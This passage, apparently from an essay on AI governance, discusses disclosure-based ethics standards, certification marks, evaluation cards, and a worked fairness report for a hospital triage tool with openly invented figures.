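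Laux and colleagues prefer a third possibility, "ethical disclosure by default". Committees would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and local people with the legitimacy to decide would use the resulting information to make the ethical choices. For triage, a technical standard might require every developer to report how many seriously ill patients its tool misses, broken down by sex, age group and need for an interpreter. The Dublin hospital and its patients would then decide which differences they could accept.

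This gives engineers a job they are good at and makes it harder for the developer to report only flattering numbers. The committee would still make some value judgements, since a group it leaves off the required list may never appear in anyone's results. A more serious problem is that local decision makers may be weak, or careless about minorities. One hospital might accept a gap that another considers outrageous, and a patient in an ambulance does not choose between them. Disclosure therefore works best when combined with a legal minimum, which elected legislators or a regulator acting for them would have to set.

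### Should there be an ethical certification mark?

Participants in the York workshop had doubts about certifying systems as ethical with a mark like the ones on electrical goods. *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (Hessami, 2024) presents one such scheme, CertifAIEd, which is run by the engineering association IEEE.

A certification mark is convenient for a buyer who has no time to read an assurance case. It works for a kettle because people broadly agree on what an electrical safety test should show, and kettles are used in much the same way everywhere. A triage tool that works well in Dublin may do badly in a rural hospital with older patients, and an update could change its behaviour overnight. The mark would also not show which standard of fairness the certifier had used. A patient could easily take it to mean that the hospital was right to use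 the tool, even if the certifier had checked only that the developer had an ethics policy.

A narrower certification mark could avoid most of these problems. An independent laboratory might certify that it had repeated the developer's tests on a particular version of the system and obtained the same numbers. This would be useful to know and would not require calling the system ethical.

### A report entry for the triage tool

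Suppose the Dublin hospital ran its tool in the background for a year. Nurses ranked 40,000 emergency patients as usual and could not see the tool's rankings. Of these patients, 2,000 turned out to be seriously ill, which the hospital defined as going into intensive care, having emergency surgery or dying within 48 hours. A "missed" patient is a seriously ill one whom the nurses or the tool ranked as able to wait. These figures are invented.

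| | Seriously ill | Missed by nurses | Missed by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who spoke English | 1,600 | 96 (6%) | 64 (4%) |
| Patients who needed an interpreter | 400 | 36 (9%) | 24 (6%) |
| All | 2,000 | 132 (6.6%) | 88 (4.4%) |

The developer's draft report says, "The system is fair." A more useful entry would separate the measurement from the decisions.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
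| What the hospital measured | The tool missed 4% of seriously ill English speakers and 6% of those who needed an interpreter. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 4.5. |
| Standard | The measured gap must be no more than 3 points. |
| Who chose it, and why | The hospital's safety board chose it before the trial, because the nurses' gap had been 3 points the year before. |
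| Who disagreed | The patients' council wanted a limit of 1 point, because it considers the nurses' gap unfair too. A statistician on the board wanted the whole confidence interval to be under 3 points. |
| Who accepted the remaining risk | The medical director accepted it for one year. If nurses follow the tool, she expects it to miss about 88 seriously ill patients. |

For a press release, the hospital could shorten this to "The tool met our safety board's limit on the gap between English speakers and patients who need an interpreter. Our patients' council thinks that limit is too lax."

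A reader can now see that the tool passes the board's standard but fails both alternatives, and that the board took the old level of inequality as the limit for the new tool. That choice may be reasonable as a first step, but it needs justification.

Waiting for enough data to meet the objections could also harm patients. The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. If the gap stayed at 2 points, the hospital would need more than six times as many patients, or over six years of records, to bring the top of the interval below 3. If the trial figures are right, the nurses would miss 44 more seriously ill patients than the tool in each of those years. The statistician's caution may still be right, but whether to wait for more data is a question of inductive risk, and the board should not leave it to him just because it involves a confidence interval.

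The last line of the entry needs to name a person who understands what she is accepting. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that safety cases no longer guarantee this understanding, because people write them in a hurry and increasingly with AI. They propose that the decision maker write down what she understands, what she does not, and whether the gaps matter. The medical director might write, for example, that nobody can tell her why the tool ranks stomach pain lower at night. Assessors could test whether she can explain the safety argument, predict what the system will do and challenge weak points. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tried the tests on real decision makers.

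### How evaluation cards compare

AI developers and testers publish scores in so many formats that readers often cannot compare them or find out how they were produced. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting system to address this. Each card combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run, and traces each score to its source. For example, a reader who sees "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" can find the particular set of advanced questions used and the rule for scoring them. The card also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and conflicting results, and shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score.

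Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. Many AI reports therefore leave even the first line of the hospital's entry incomplete, although that line involves the fewest value judgements.

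The cards would work well with the hospital's entry. A card could hold the technical details behind the first line, but its four signals do not cover who chose a limit, who objected or who accepted the remaining risk. Earlier schemes that relied on people completing forms did not catch on, so software fills in most of the card from published documents. These seldom record disagreements on a hospital's safety board. Somebody would have to write those down, but the hospital should probably do this only for the few results that decide whether it uses the tool.

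### What disclosure cannot fix

People cannot disclose a value judgement they have not noticed. The hospital counted patients as seriously ill partly by whether they went into intensive care. If doctors are slower to send patients there when they cannot talk to them, the count misses some seriously ill patients who needed an interpreter, and the true gap may be larger than 2 points. The developers of the American health model made the same kind of mistake with costs. The comparison with nurses has a similar flaw, because a patient whom a nurse rushed to a doctor may have avoided intensive care as a result, and would then not count as a success for the nurse. Publishing a definition gives outsiders a chance to spot such problems, though the problems may still go unnoticed.

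The line for disagreement includes only people who were asked. A homeless man who left the waiting room before a nurse saw him is not on the patients' council, and he may not appear in the trial either.

Disclosure can also become a routine that protects the organisation. Kroll and colleagues criticise audits and documentation that people carry out as rituals, without considering how they lead to safer outcomes. They also warn against shifting responsibility for safety to front-line developers or users. For example, a hospital could fully disclose a risk and then tell an injured patient that it had been public all along, even though he could not have avoided the risk because he had no other emergency department to go to.

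Somebody therefore has to be able to act on what the entry shows. The hospital could give its patients' council the right to demand a review by the health regulator, or make the medical director's acceptance lapse after a year unless she renews it in public. Without some such power, the council may see its objection printed every year with no effect, and its members may reasonably stop coming, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did.
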